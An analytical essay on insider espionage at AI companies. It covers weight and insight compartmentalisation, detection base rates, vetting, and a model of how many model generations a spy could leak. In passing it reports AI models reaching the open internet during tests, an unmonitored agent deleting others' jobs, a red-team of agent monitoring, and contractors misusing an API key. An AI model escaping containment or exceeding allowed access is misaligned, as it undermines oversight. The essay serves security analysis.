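A company can protect weights by limiting where they are stored, who can access them and what those people can do with them. RAND calls central storage a precondition for many other controls, because a company can't guard copies it has lost track of. In May 2025 Thiergart said some researchers still had weights on their own laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centres.

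At RAND's third level, the company keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places. It may have one copy for training, another for research and another for serving customers, but researchers cannot make more copies for themselves. The weights stay on the server, and researchers use them through software that allows only certain operations, such as sending text to the model and receiving an answer, or training the model further.

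Reducing the number of authorised people also helps. In Sella Nevo's example, where a company is 98 per cent confident in each of 50 employees, the chance of no leak is little more than a third. With 20 employees it rises to about 67 per cent (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). That still leaves a one in three chance that the company's most valuable file leaks, so a shorter list is not enough by itself.

RAND and the SL5 standard therefore call for approval by more than one person before anyone does something sensitive with the weights. Under the standard, at least one of the two must be a custodian at the highest sensitivity level. The company enforces the rule technically, for instance by splitting a secret key so that neither person can use it alone. The standard also advises rotating these duties, which makes it harder for two people to plan a theft together. Even custodians may not be alone in the secure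 areas, and everyone else needs an escort.

Dana's access can still carry over to Model B under two-person approval, but she needs a colleague's agreement for each transfer, and a colleague who isn't working for her handlers may ask what it is for. The protection is weaker if requests are so frequent that people approve them without checking.

The standard also separates the weights from most research. Programs that need direct access to the weights run in an isolated part of the company's network called a weight enclave. Only code the company has tested and approved can run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in even if other defences fail. Most experiments run outside the enclave, so a researcher can contribute to every new model for years without ever working on a machine that holds the weights.

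### Insights spread through the company

Many more people need to know how a model works than need its weights. RAND's examples are researchers who look for improvements and engineers who make the model run more efficiently. A single training method may exist as code, as a document and in people's heads, and each form needs a different kind of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think a company probably cannot gather all its insights in one place.

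The main defence they propose is to divide the secrets into compartments. They worked out the five levels of protection with the help of 20 experts, and illustrate them with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen. Her company has found a training recipe that saves a lot of computing. She works on a different team, which selects training data, and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

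| Level | Attackers it should withstand | How the company divides its insights | What Chen receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Secure logins and encrypted messages, but any employee can open any team's work | The full recipe |
| 2 | Professionals after easy targets | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | A summary from the head of the training team |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Compartments with code names, lists of authorised people and their own confidentiality agreements | A summary without the recipe's details, through a channel that records the transfer |
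| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and approval by two people | A similar summary, marked so that a leaked copy can be traced to her |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Separate secure buildings, and staff who work in only one of the most sensitive compartments | A summary that two people prepare, a security officer checks and staff carry over by hand |

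With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 2 she gets much less, and the company needs no new technology for this because it relies on managers to ask what she needs to know. From level 3, the company's computer systems also enforce the boundaries between compartments, and anyone who asks for material from many compartments will leave a pattern that security staff can notice.

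If Chen were the spy, each level after the first would make her less useful to a foreign service. But if the spy were Dana, who works on the recipe, she would have a good reason to see it at every level. The fourth and fifth levels would stop her from collecting other teams' secrets and from opening the most sensitive material alone. She could then supply less of each model, but she could still pass on the part she helped create.

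Whether her access carries over also depends on where the company draws the boundaries between compartments. If one compartment contains everything about training recipes, Dana can see the recipe for Model A, then Model B, then Model C, all with the same permission. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest possible boundaries, including one between existing capabilities and future research. With that boundary, Dana would need new permission to move from today's model to the next one, and the company could then ask whether she still needs access.

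Separating work on one model from work on the next would be hard in practice, because people who improve one model often have the ideas for the next. A company could put Dana's old and new work in separate compartments, but she would still know about both.

Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods behind a model, so an insights compartment is only as secure as the weights it helped to produce. The researchers start with protecting the weights and then add controls on insights. But a company can protect the two at different levels. In the researchers' example, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

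### OpenAI's shared code store

A November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, known as a monorepo. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and on Slack, a workplace chat service.

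Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information relatively easily.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It said the shared store does not contain all its code or critical details of its models, such as the weights. Both OpenAI and one of the five people said the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

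Both accounts may be true, because a store can hold most of a company's code without its most valuable secrets, and practices may have changed. The five people are anonymous and some of the concerns are years old, while OpenAI has an interest in reassuring customers and investors. Neither account shows how much an ordinary engineer could learn about the next model today.

If projects are kept in a shared store, Dana has access to each new one from the start unless somebody decides to restrict it. With separate stores, she can see a new project only if somebody gives her access.

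A very large store of material used to have some protection because it was hard to search, but AsiaOne reports that AI agents can now sift through that much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a related problem with AI coding assistants, which may have wider access to a company's code than the person using them and so could reveal part of a project that the person has no permission to open. A new access list for Model B would be much less useful if every employee could ask an assistant that had read all the model's code.

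Prosecutors say Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look for information about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The allegation does not concern model secrets, and no court has ruled on it.

### Contractors who reached a model outside their work

Anthropic disclosed that people had gained access to a new model without its permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the case in an account of the risk report Anthropic published that August. Anthropic pays outside suppliers for people who write and rate conversations with its models to produce training data. A few of these contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model over a network, and then used models outside their assigned work.

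One of them was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was not on general release. The unauthorised route stayed open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview through it for about two of those weeks. The Next Web does not say how often they used it. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights or customer data, or broke into the company's main networks.

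The contractors could use the model but not copy it, so they lost access when Anthropic closed the route. Dana would be in the same position if she could use Model B but not reach its weights.

Mythos Preview was available through the route for only part of the time, possibly because Anthropic connected it later to systems the contractors could already reach. If so, they did not have to do anything new to get it. The Next Web does not explain the shorter availability, so this is a guess.

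The case also shows why a company has to count people who are not its employees. Around 50,000 outside workers had access to the same kind of platform between May 2025 and April 2026, and the suppliers, not Anthropic, vetted them. Most could have used only the models their task required, and very few could have reached anything secret.

### What tighter access costs

Access controls slow down research because researchers learn from each other's work. At level 1, Chen gets an immediate answer to her question. At level 5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment and has to send the question through an administrator. If the summary she receives leaves out something important, she has to ask again. She may also never hear of a method that would have solved her problem.

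Some of the experts whom RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company aggressively cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND suggested relying more on software that lets people use the weights without copying them, which makes the exact number of people less important. The experts also disagreed about whether limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights would hardly affect normal work or severely harm it.

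Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts on both sides generally didn't dispute that insights need protection or that strong controls would be a heavy burden. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth that burden. The first two security levels add little burden, and the third noticeably limits daily work. The fourth restricts foreign travel and lets people work remotely only from a few approved places. At the fifth, nobody works on protected insights from home, and some staff might have to live at or beside the secure site.

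Thiergart, who helped to write the SL5 standard, thinks AI companies could not simply copy the practices of government agencies. She said in 2025 that the extreme division of information typical of American insider-threat programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that government clearances take too long. Many technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens, and she thought the companies could not replace them. Few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The standard's weight enclaves partly address this problem by reserving the strictest rules for the weights and letting researchers try out new code more freely elsewhere.

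Competition makes each company's choice harder. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some employees who had complained to OpenAI's management concluded that it cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders and foreign states. One person told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, which suggests that it was willing by then to give up some speed.

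A rough calculation shows how the dispute between the two sides depends on the chance of a spy and on how much tighter access slows research. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals, a spy with continuing access would remove the whole lead, and tighter access would stop the spy but slow research by a tenth, or about 1.2 months of work a year. Tighter access then protects more of the lead than it loses if the chance of having such a spy is above 20 per cent (1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2). If it slowed research by only 2 per cent, the chance would need to be above 4 per cent.

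All these numbers are invented, and real controls would stop only some spies. The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone besides the company, such as the danger of someone misusing a powerful model. A company that considers only its own lead will therefore accept less delay than a government might want.

Most researchers can do their work without being able to copy the weights, so a company can take that ability away with fairly little disruption. But keeping them from each other's ideas would sacrifice some of the progress those ideas would bring. An insider at a well-run company is therefore likely to lose access to the weights of new models well before losing access to the ideas behind them.

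## How soon would an AI company find a long-serving insider?

An insider whose access carries over to new models can keep supplying secrets until they leave the company or somebody finds out. How soon somebody finds out depends mostly on where the first clue comes from, and a company cannot get some of the clues that have exposed spies in government.

### Where the first clue comes from

| Source of the clue | Example | Can a company use it? | Can a government use it? |
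|---|---|---|---|
| Someone inside the foreign service | A KGB defector's files named Robert Lipka | Only if a government passes on a warning | Yes, through defectors and agents |
| Wiretaps and surveillance | Orders under the 1978 surveillance Act | Only on its own premises and systems | Yes, usually with a court's approval |
| Reports by colleagues or family | John Walker's former wife | Yes, mainly from colleagues | Yes |
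| Unexplained money | Aldrich Ames's bank deposits | Hardly, because it cannot demand bank records | Yes |
| Records of computer use | Linwei Ding's uploads | Yes | Yes, on its own systems or with a warrant |
| The secret turning up elsewhere | Hao Zhang's patent applications | Yes, if a rival reveals it | Sometimes |

A source inside the foreign intelligence service can expose even a spy who makes no mistakes at work, but the exposure may come very late. Lipka had been out of touch with the Soviets for 22 years when the FBI arrested him. An AI company has no agents in foreign intelligence services, so it depends on a friendly government to learn about the spy and warn it, as Western officials reportedly did for Twitter. A government that knows about a spy may still not warn the company, because doing so could expose its own source.

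Family members often know more than anyone at work, but they may not want to tell the company, or may not know whom to tell. Colleagues see less, and they notice a change in someone only if they have known that person for a while. At a company that has doubled in size in a year, many colleagues have not known each other long enough.

Money was a good clue to Ames because his house cost far more than a CIA officer could normally afford. It would be a weaker clue at an AI company, where an employee who has sold shares can buy an expensive house without surprising anybody. It doesn't help to find someone like Ana Montes, who spied out of conviction.

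A company is best placed to find an insider through its records of computer use. Walker photographed paper documents, and for years Ames carried them out of the building. An AI company does nearly all its work on computers it controls, and it can record what each account opens, copies and sends. But those records won't show an employee hearing a good idea in a meeting and repeating it over dinner.

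### Records that nobody has searched

Google held the evidence against Ding for up to 19 months before a tip prompted anyone to look at it. Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2026, in incidents involving AI models and contractors rather than spies.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models read and wrote, and identified four cybersecurity tests in which the models had reached the open internet (Stan 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The four people who began the CIA's search for Ames could not have read so much. But the earliest incident dates to April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter that Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to Anthropic, drawing on the company's own account. Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed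 a similar failure.

| What happened | Time before the company noticed | What alerted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads at Google | Up to 19 months | A tip from outside |
| Anthropic's models reaching the internet during tests | About three months for the earliest | A similar failure at OpenAI |
| Contractors using Anthropic's models outside their assigned work | Several weeks | A tip from outside |
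| The recorder at OpenAI | About two days | Staff found it |

In three of the four cases, something outside the company prompted it to act. This is a small sample, and it may leave out problems that companies caught early and never announced. The companies acted quickly once they had a reason to, Google within about an hour and Anthropic within 90 minutes.

In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and one of the agents it started deleted a large number of other jobs. The company was not monitoring these agents, and people noticed them only because of the deletions, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thinks the agent made an honest mistake but has no record to check this against. A spy who copies a file deletes nothing, so there would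 be no such damage for people to notice.

### Why testing everyone produces so many false alarms

A company could test all its staff rather than wait for a clue. The best-known calculation of what would happen is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. In the calculation, a hypothetical organisation gives a polygraph test to all 10,000 of its employees, ten of whom are spies.

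The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90 per cent of the time. A coin toss would score 0.50 and a perfect test 1. The committee thought a real screening test was unlikely to reach 0.90.

The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The committee worked out two choices.

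| Where the examiner sets the bar | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| High, to accuse few innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the low bar, the test catches eight of the ten spies, but it also wrongly fails 16 per cent of the 9,990 innocent employees, or about 1,598 people. Only about one in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy, because the company has 999 innocent employees for every spy.

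The high bar looks more practical because only 41 people fail, and about one in 20 of them is a spy. But eight of the ten spies pass, and their employer may trust them more than before. Ames passed a lie-detector test in 1991, and the CIA put its inquiry on hold. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening staff.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private American employers from screening people with lie detectors, as the agencies do. The calculation still matters for AI companies because it applies to any test for something rare, including interviews, background checks and software.

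It also shows why limiting access makes a spy easier to find. Suppose a secret leaks that only 50 people could reach, and investigators are sure that one of them leaked it. A test as good as the committee's, with the low bar, would wrongly flag about eight of the 49 innocent people and have an 80 per cent chance of flagging the spy. About one in 11 of the people flagged would then be the spy, compared with one in 200. After the arrest at OpenAI, researchers argued for tighter controls on what employees can reach (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*).

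### Software that flags unusual behaviour

Many companies use software that compares what each employee does with what they and their colleagues normally do. It might raise an alarm when someone opens far more files than usual, or files unrelated to their job.

Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, one of them a spy. Each month, its monitoring software flags 1 per cent of the innocent employees and has a 60 per cent chance of flagging the spy. These figures are invented and fairly generous to the software. The security team gets about 40 false alarms a month, and about one alarm in 68 is real. If false alarms fall at random, the software will flag about 450 innocent people at least once in a year.

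A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose an investigator checks whether each flagged person's current project explains the alarm, and this clears 95 per cent of the innocent people but also wrongly clears 20 per cent of the spies. That leaves two false alarms a month, and about one in five of the remaining alarms is real. But the chance of catching the spy in a given month falls from 60 to 48 per cent.

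Each month probably isn't an independent chance to catch the spy, so that 48 per cent need not mean the spy would be caught within a few months. An employee who takes only what the job requires looks as normal in June as in January, so a year of monitoring may add little to what the first month showed.

Published test results can make this kind of software look better than it would be in practice. Few organisations release their real logs, so researchers often use artificial ones made at Carnegie Mellon University. In one popular version, 70 of 1,000 employees are malicious. The software in the example above would catch 42 of them with about nine false alarms, so four out of five of its alarms would be right. At the company with one spy in 4,000, it would raise 67 false alarms for every correct one.

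The second check takes much less work with AI, because a model can read the file or message behind an alarm instead of only counting alarms. Anthropic already does this with the records of its own AI agents. According to the blogger's summary, one system picks out suspicious activity, another removes false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week.

In February and March 2026, someone from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is the closest thing to a recent public test of such a system at an AI developer, but it covered the monitoring of AI agents and does not show how often the system would catch a human spy.

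A different search suggests how far AI can narrow a large set of records. For eleven months, Anthropic mistakenly left its biological-weapons filters off for contractors, who had about 133 million exchanges with its models in that time. The company later had a model search the transcripts it still held. Excluding those in which people were deliberately testing the safeguards, the model flagged only 62, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

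People can read 62 transcripts in a day or two. But a short list shows only that the search raised few false alarms, not how much it missed. A spy's activity is also harder to recognise than a question about a dangerous virus, because an engineer who reads next month's training code is usually just doing her job.

### What vetting can and cannot catch

Vetting applicants has the same problem with false alarms, and it can catch only people who are already spies when they apply. Suppose a company vets 2,000 prospective hires in a year, two of whom are spies for a foreign service. If vetting catches half of the spies and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of everyone else, it stops one spy and turns away about 40 innocent applicants. If a foreign service then recruits three more employees after they join, vetting has stopped one spy out of five.

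Screening applicants works better against people who lie about who they are. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected this to continue (Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A company can check whether an applicant is the person named on a passport, but it can't know when hiring an honest 28-year-old engineer whether they will give in to pressure four years later. Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

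Repeating the checks gives a company another chance to catch people who have changed since the last one, but such checks can miss someone who is already spying, as Herbig and Wiskoff's cases showed.

### How well protected are the companies now?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels (SL3), according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on the security of AI companies' internal models, also puts leading developers at roughly SL3.

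Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has studied the two companies' security, told the paper more bluntly that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks they would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, which could also slow the development of their models.

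Anthropic disputed how the paper described the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company's software stops people from copying the weights or how often anyone reads its alerts.

But Anthropic's own account is not very different. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its protection of model weights was meant to stop unsophisticated insiders and most attackers who do not work for a state. It put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, along with states that specifically target the company, including by compromising an insider. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic kept sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope, and added that no leading AI developer, including itself, had the security needed to stop them.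 The company says it is investing heavily to reach that level of security.

In the February report, Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request access for a limited time. An ordinary engineer with no training in espionage could meet this definition, so it covers many of the people who would be most useful to a foreign service.

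Anthropic has defences against these people, but it puts them out of scope because it does not promise that those defences will work. The February report lists ten notable controls on the weights. Several, such as security keys for logging in and rules that reject requests from unapproved networks, mainly stop outsiders with stolen passwords. Three would be more likely to slow or expose an employee: limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, approval by a second person, and central monitoring for unusual patterns.

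Anthropic also plans an "eyes on everything" state for its AI development, in which it would log all critical development work and have AI check the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by human insiders. The blogger thezvi (2026), who quotes this plan in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the company is not close to achieving all of it. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its monitoring of AI use does not yet cover all employees, or all activity on its most sensitive computers.

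None of these ratings measures how fast a company would find a spy. A company at SL3 might have excellent investigators or very poor ones.

### Hiring spy-catchers

The companies have been hiring more people for counterintelligence work. According to Ma, figures that Reuters compiled from the employment tracker Revelio Labs show that Anthropic hired nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

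These numbers are large compared with the search for Ames, which at one point had only one investigator. If everyone Anthropic has hired since 2024 stayed, it would have 56 people. But the figures count new hires rather than current staff, and some of those hired presumably watch for hackers and other outside threats. New investigators also need time to learn what normal work looks like at an AI company. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, told Reuters there were too few experienced people to meet demand.

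Constantin, summarising another Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. It has also put turnstiles and closed-off areas in its offices. Meta's laboratory for its most advanced AI has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

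### Would they be faster than the CIA and the FBI?

There are good reasons to think so. An AI company has much fuller records than the CIA had in 1985, and AI can search them in days. The CIA and FBI also had trouble believing that one of their own people was a spy, and each spent years looking in the wrong place. AI companies can learn from those mistakes. A suspect was arrested nine days after OpenAI found the recorder, whereas the FBI arrested Ames more than four years after his colleague's report.

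A company also needs less proof than a prosecutor, who has to convince a jury before an employee can be imprisoned. To end the supply of models, the company only has to take away the employee's access, which it can do while still unsure of the employee's guilt. Even a dismissal for an unrelated reason would stop the spy from getting the next model.

On the other hand, the agencies had sources in foreign services and legal powers to follow suspects and read their bank records, which AI companies lack. Even so, they took almost nine years to catch Ames and 16 to catch Montes. AI companies also hire quickly, and they tend to have open cultures in which people routinely read each other's work, so an employee who asks about another team's project may seem keen rather than suspicious. A company that is about to sell shares or release a product also has reasons not to look too hard for bad news.

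The records may become harder to interpret. AI agents now do a great deal of work under employees' accounts, reading thousands of files in the time a person takes to read one. Software trained to flag an engineer who opens 500 files in a day will flag everyone who uses an agent, unless it can distinguish the agent's activity from the person's.

Which side is right probably depends on what the spy takes. Weights are huge files that few people need to copy, and the spy has to remove a new set for each model. Each removal gives the company another chance to notice, at a moment when its records are most useful. A company that properly restricts and monitors copying would likely catch the spy much sooner than the CIA caught Ames, perhaps at the first or second attempt.

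Someone who passes on ideas is harder to catch through computer records. Montes memorised what she read for her job, so better records would have shown only an analyst reading about Cuba. To catch an engineer who did the same, a company would need a tip from a colleague, a relative or a friendly government, and its logs would not make that tip arrive sooner. Such an engineer could plausibly last as long as the spies in government did. No public data exist from which to calculate a discovery rate for either kind of insider at an AI company.

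### Should companies vet people by nationality?

Some people would vet employees from countries that run large espionage programmes more closely, or not hire them for sensitive work at all. Critics object that this punishes people for where they were born. It would also drive away talent that the companies badly need, since, as Thiergart points out, they could not replace their many foreign technical staff.

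In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. The department also prosecuted academics under the programme over undisclosed ties to China, and several of those cases collapsed. Critics said the programme cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin in general, and the department ended it in 2022.

People who favour closer checks reply that the risk is uneven. A government can threaten an employee's parents if they live under its control, appeal to the employee's loyalty, or offer a career at home. Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty, both came from the countries they were allegedly planning to help or return to. American export rules already treat nationality as relevant, and can require a licence before a foreign national sees certain controlled technology.

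The reply is somewhat persuasive, but nationality would still be a poor test. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 come from a country that worries it. Two of the 1,000 are spies, and so are two of the other 4,000. An employee from that country is four times as likely to be a spy as anyone else. If the company dismissed all 1,000, it would lose 998 innocent people and still have two spies. The foreign intelligence service could also respond by recruiting more people of other nationalities.

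Citizenship is no guarantee of loyalty. Walker, Ames, Hanssen and Montes were all American citizens, as was everyone else on Herbig's list. The list leaves out foreigners, so it can't show whether citizens are safer or riskier than they are, but a company that watched only its foreign staff would miss a well-established kind of spy.

A fairer approach is to set the checks by job. Everyone who can copy the weights would answer the same questions about money, foreign contacts and relatives whom a government could threaten, whatever their nationality. Some unfairness would remain, because an engineer from Shanghai or Riyadh will have more foreign relatives to explain than one from Ohio. American law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in some jobs that need a security clearance, so a company would have to be careful how it used the answers.

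How the company treats the employees a foreign service is most likely to approach also affects its chances of finding a spy, because they are often the first to know that the service is recruiting. An engineer who gets a strange call about her parents may report it if she expects help. If she expects to lose her job, she has good reason to keep quiet, and the caller can then threaten to reveal that she hid the call.

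## How many models could one insider supply, and what would they be worth?

Nobody knows how quickly spies at AI companies are discovered, or how often a spy's access carries over to a new model. But we can use guesses about both to calculate the expected number of models a spy would supply, and see which guess affects it most.

### The calculation

Suppose Dana, the engineer who passes on her company's secrets, has just delivered the weights of one model. Whether she delivers the next depends on four quantities:

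- **g** is the time between model generations, in years.
- **r** is the discovery rate per year.
- **a** is the chance that her access carries over to the next model, which includes the chance that she still works at the company.
- **d** is the added risk that a delivery gives her away, for instance because someone notices the copying.

If the risk of discovery is the same every day, her chance of lasting until the next model is e^(−rg), where e is about 2.718. With r = 0.5 and g = 0.5, her chance is e^(−0.25), or 78 per cent. At a rate of 1, the company finds about 63 per cent of spies within a year, not all of them, because the risk applies only to those still hidden.

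Dana also has to get away with the delivery she has just made, which has a chance of 1 − d, and she needs access to the new model. Her chance of supplying it is therefore:

s = a(1 − d)e^(−rg)

She has already supplied one model. She supplies a second with probability s, a third with probability s², and so on. The expected total is 1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s), which is two models if s is 0.5 and ten if s is 0.9.

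The three cases below assume a new model every six months (g = 0.5) and no added risk from deliveries (d = 0). The other values are made up to cover a wide range.

| Case | r | a | s | Expected models | Chance that the first model is the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | About 10 | 10% |
| Moderate controls | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 45% |
| Strict controls | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 70% |

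Sources would vary widely around these averages. With weak controls, about half would supply seven models or fewer, and one in seven would supply 20 or more.

A small risk from each delivery (d) greatly reduces the number of models expected from a source who would otherwise last. With weak controls, d = 0.1 lowers s from 0.90 to 0.81 and the expected total from about 10 models to 5.4. With d = 0.3, the total falls to 2.7. With strict controls, d = 0.1 hardly changes the total, because most sources never reach a second delivery.

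### How often the companies replace their models

The value of g depends on what counts as a new model. These are the release dates of OpenAI's numbered GPT models from February 2025 to April 2026 and Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. The OpenAI dates leave out smaller models such as GPT-4.1.

| Company | Model | Release | Days since the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | |
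| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 161 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | |
| | Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| | Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

The average gap between numbered releases is 70 days for OpenAI and 72 for Anthropic, so g is about 0.2 if every release counts. But some of these updates may be small, and a thief who had GPT-5.1 might not have risked much to get GPT-5.2 a month later. Whole-number releases are further apart. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped one capability index by 23 October 2026, so the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 took at most about 14 months. The worked cases use a gap of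 six months, which is between these two figures.

| Case | g = 0.2 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 14.5 models | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Moderate controls | 2.7 models | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Strict controls | 1.7 models | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Faster releases give the source more models to take. With weak controls, the total rises from 10.4 to 14.5, but those models cover about three years instead of about five, because the source has to keep access through more changes of model.

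That is probably too pessimistic for the spy. Access is more likely to survive a ten-week update than a move to a whole new project, so a should be higher when g is short. If a falls at the same rate per year as in the original weak case, a source with a new release every ten weeks would again last about five years and supply about 25 models.

### Which input matters most

When models come every six months, the expected total in the weak case is about 10 models. Raising the discovery rate tenfold to its strict level (r = 1) cuts that to 2.4. Lowering the chance of keeping access to its strict level (a = 0.5) instead has a similar effect, cutting the total to 1.9. With ten-week releases, the expected total is 4.5 models after the first change alone and 2.0 after the second alone.

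The difference arises because frequent releases give the company less time between them to find a spy, but the spy still needs access to every new model. Access also limits the total. If a is 0.7, even a spy the company never caught would supply only 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, models on average. A company that releases models often could therefore gain more by deciding again for each model who needs its weights than by speeding up its investigations, provided it actually removes people.

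Ordinary staff turnover also lowers a. If a fifth of employees leave each year, the chance that one is still there six months later is about 89 per cent. The 0.95 in the weak case therefore requires a source who is less likely to leave than the average engineer, which a foreign service would try to arrange.

Weights and algorithmic insights need different inputs. Suppose weights have a = 0.5, d = 0.3 and r = 0.5, because the company restricts copying and watches for it. The source would supply 1.4 models on average. If the same company lets staff discuss methods freely, insights might have a = 0.9, d = 0.01 and r = 0.2, and the source could report on 5.2 generations. These numbers are guesses too, but a source probably could supply insights for more generations than weights.

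### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes a constant risk of discovery. Among known American spies, the risk was highest in the first year, so a source who gets through that year may last longer than the formula implies. Their median time from first act to arrest was about two years, which corresponds to a constant rate of 0.35 a year. At that rate, with a = 0.7 and g = 0.5, the formula gives 2.4 models. The true rate would be lower if many spies are never caught.

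It also treats all sources alike. Suppose half of them face the weak case and half the strict one. The average total is then 5.9 models, but averaging the two values of s before using the formula gives only 2.5. A few sources who are very hard to find can account for most of the models lost. This makes the danger harder to estimate, because we learn least about those sources from public cases.

The totals in the tables start from a source's first successful delivery, and many attempts fail before that. If only half of would-be sources ever deliver anything, the expected total per attempt is half the figure in the tables.

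Finally, the inputs may change together. A company that discovers a leak may cut access and search its records at the same time, even if it can't tell who was responsible. A source who fears this may skip a model or stop spying, as Robert Hanssen did twice.

### What one stolen model is worth

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If one of these open-weight models matches a stolen model three months after the stolen one came out, the thief has had at most a three-month advantage over everyone else.

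Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Four well-known open-weight models that Raschka lists were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out.

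Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the gap on its own index had averaged four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

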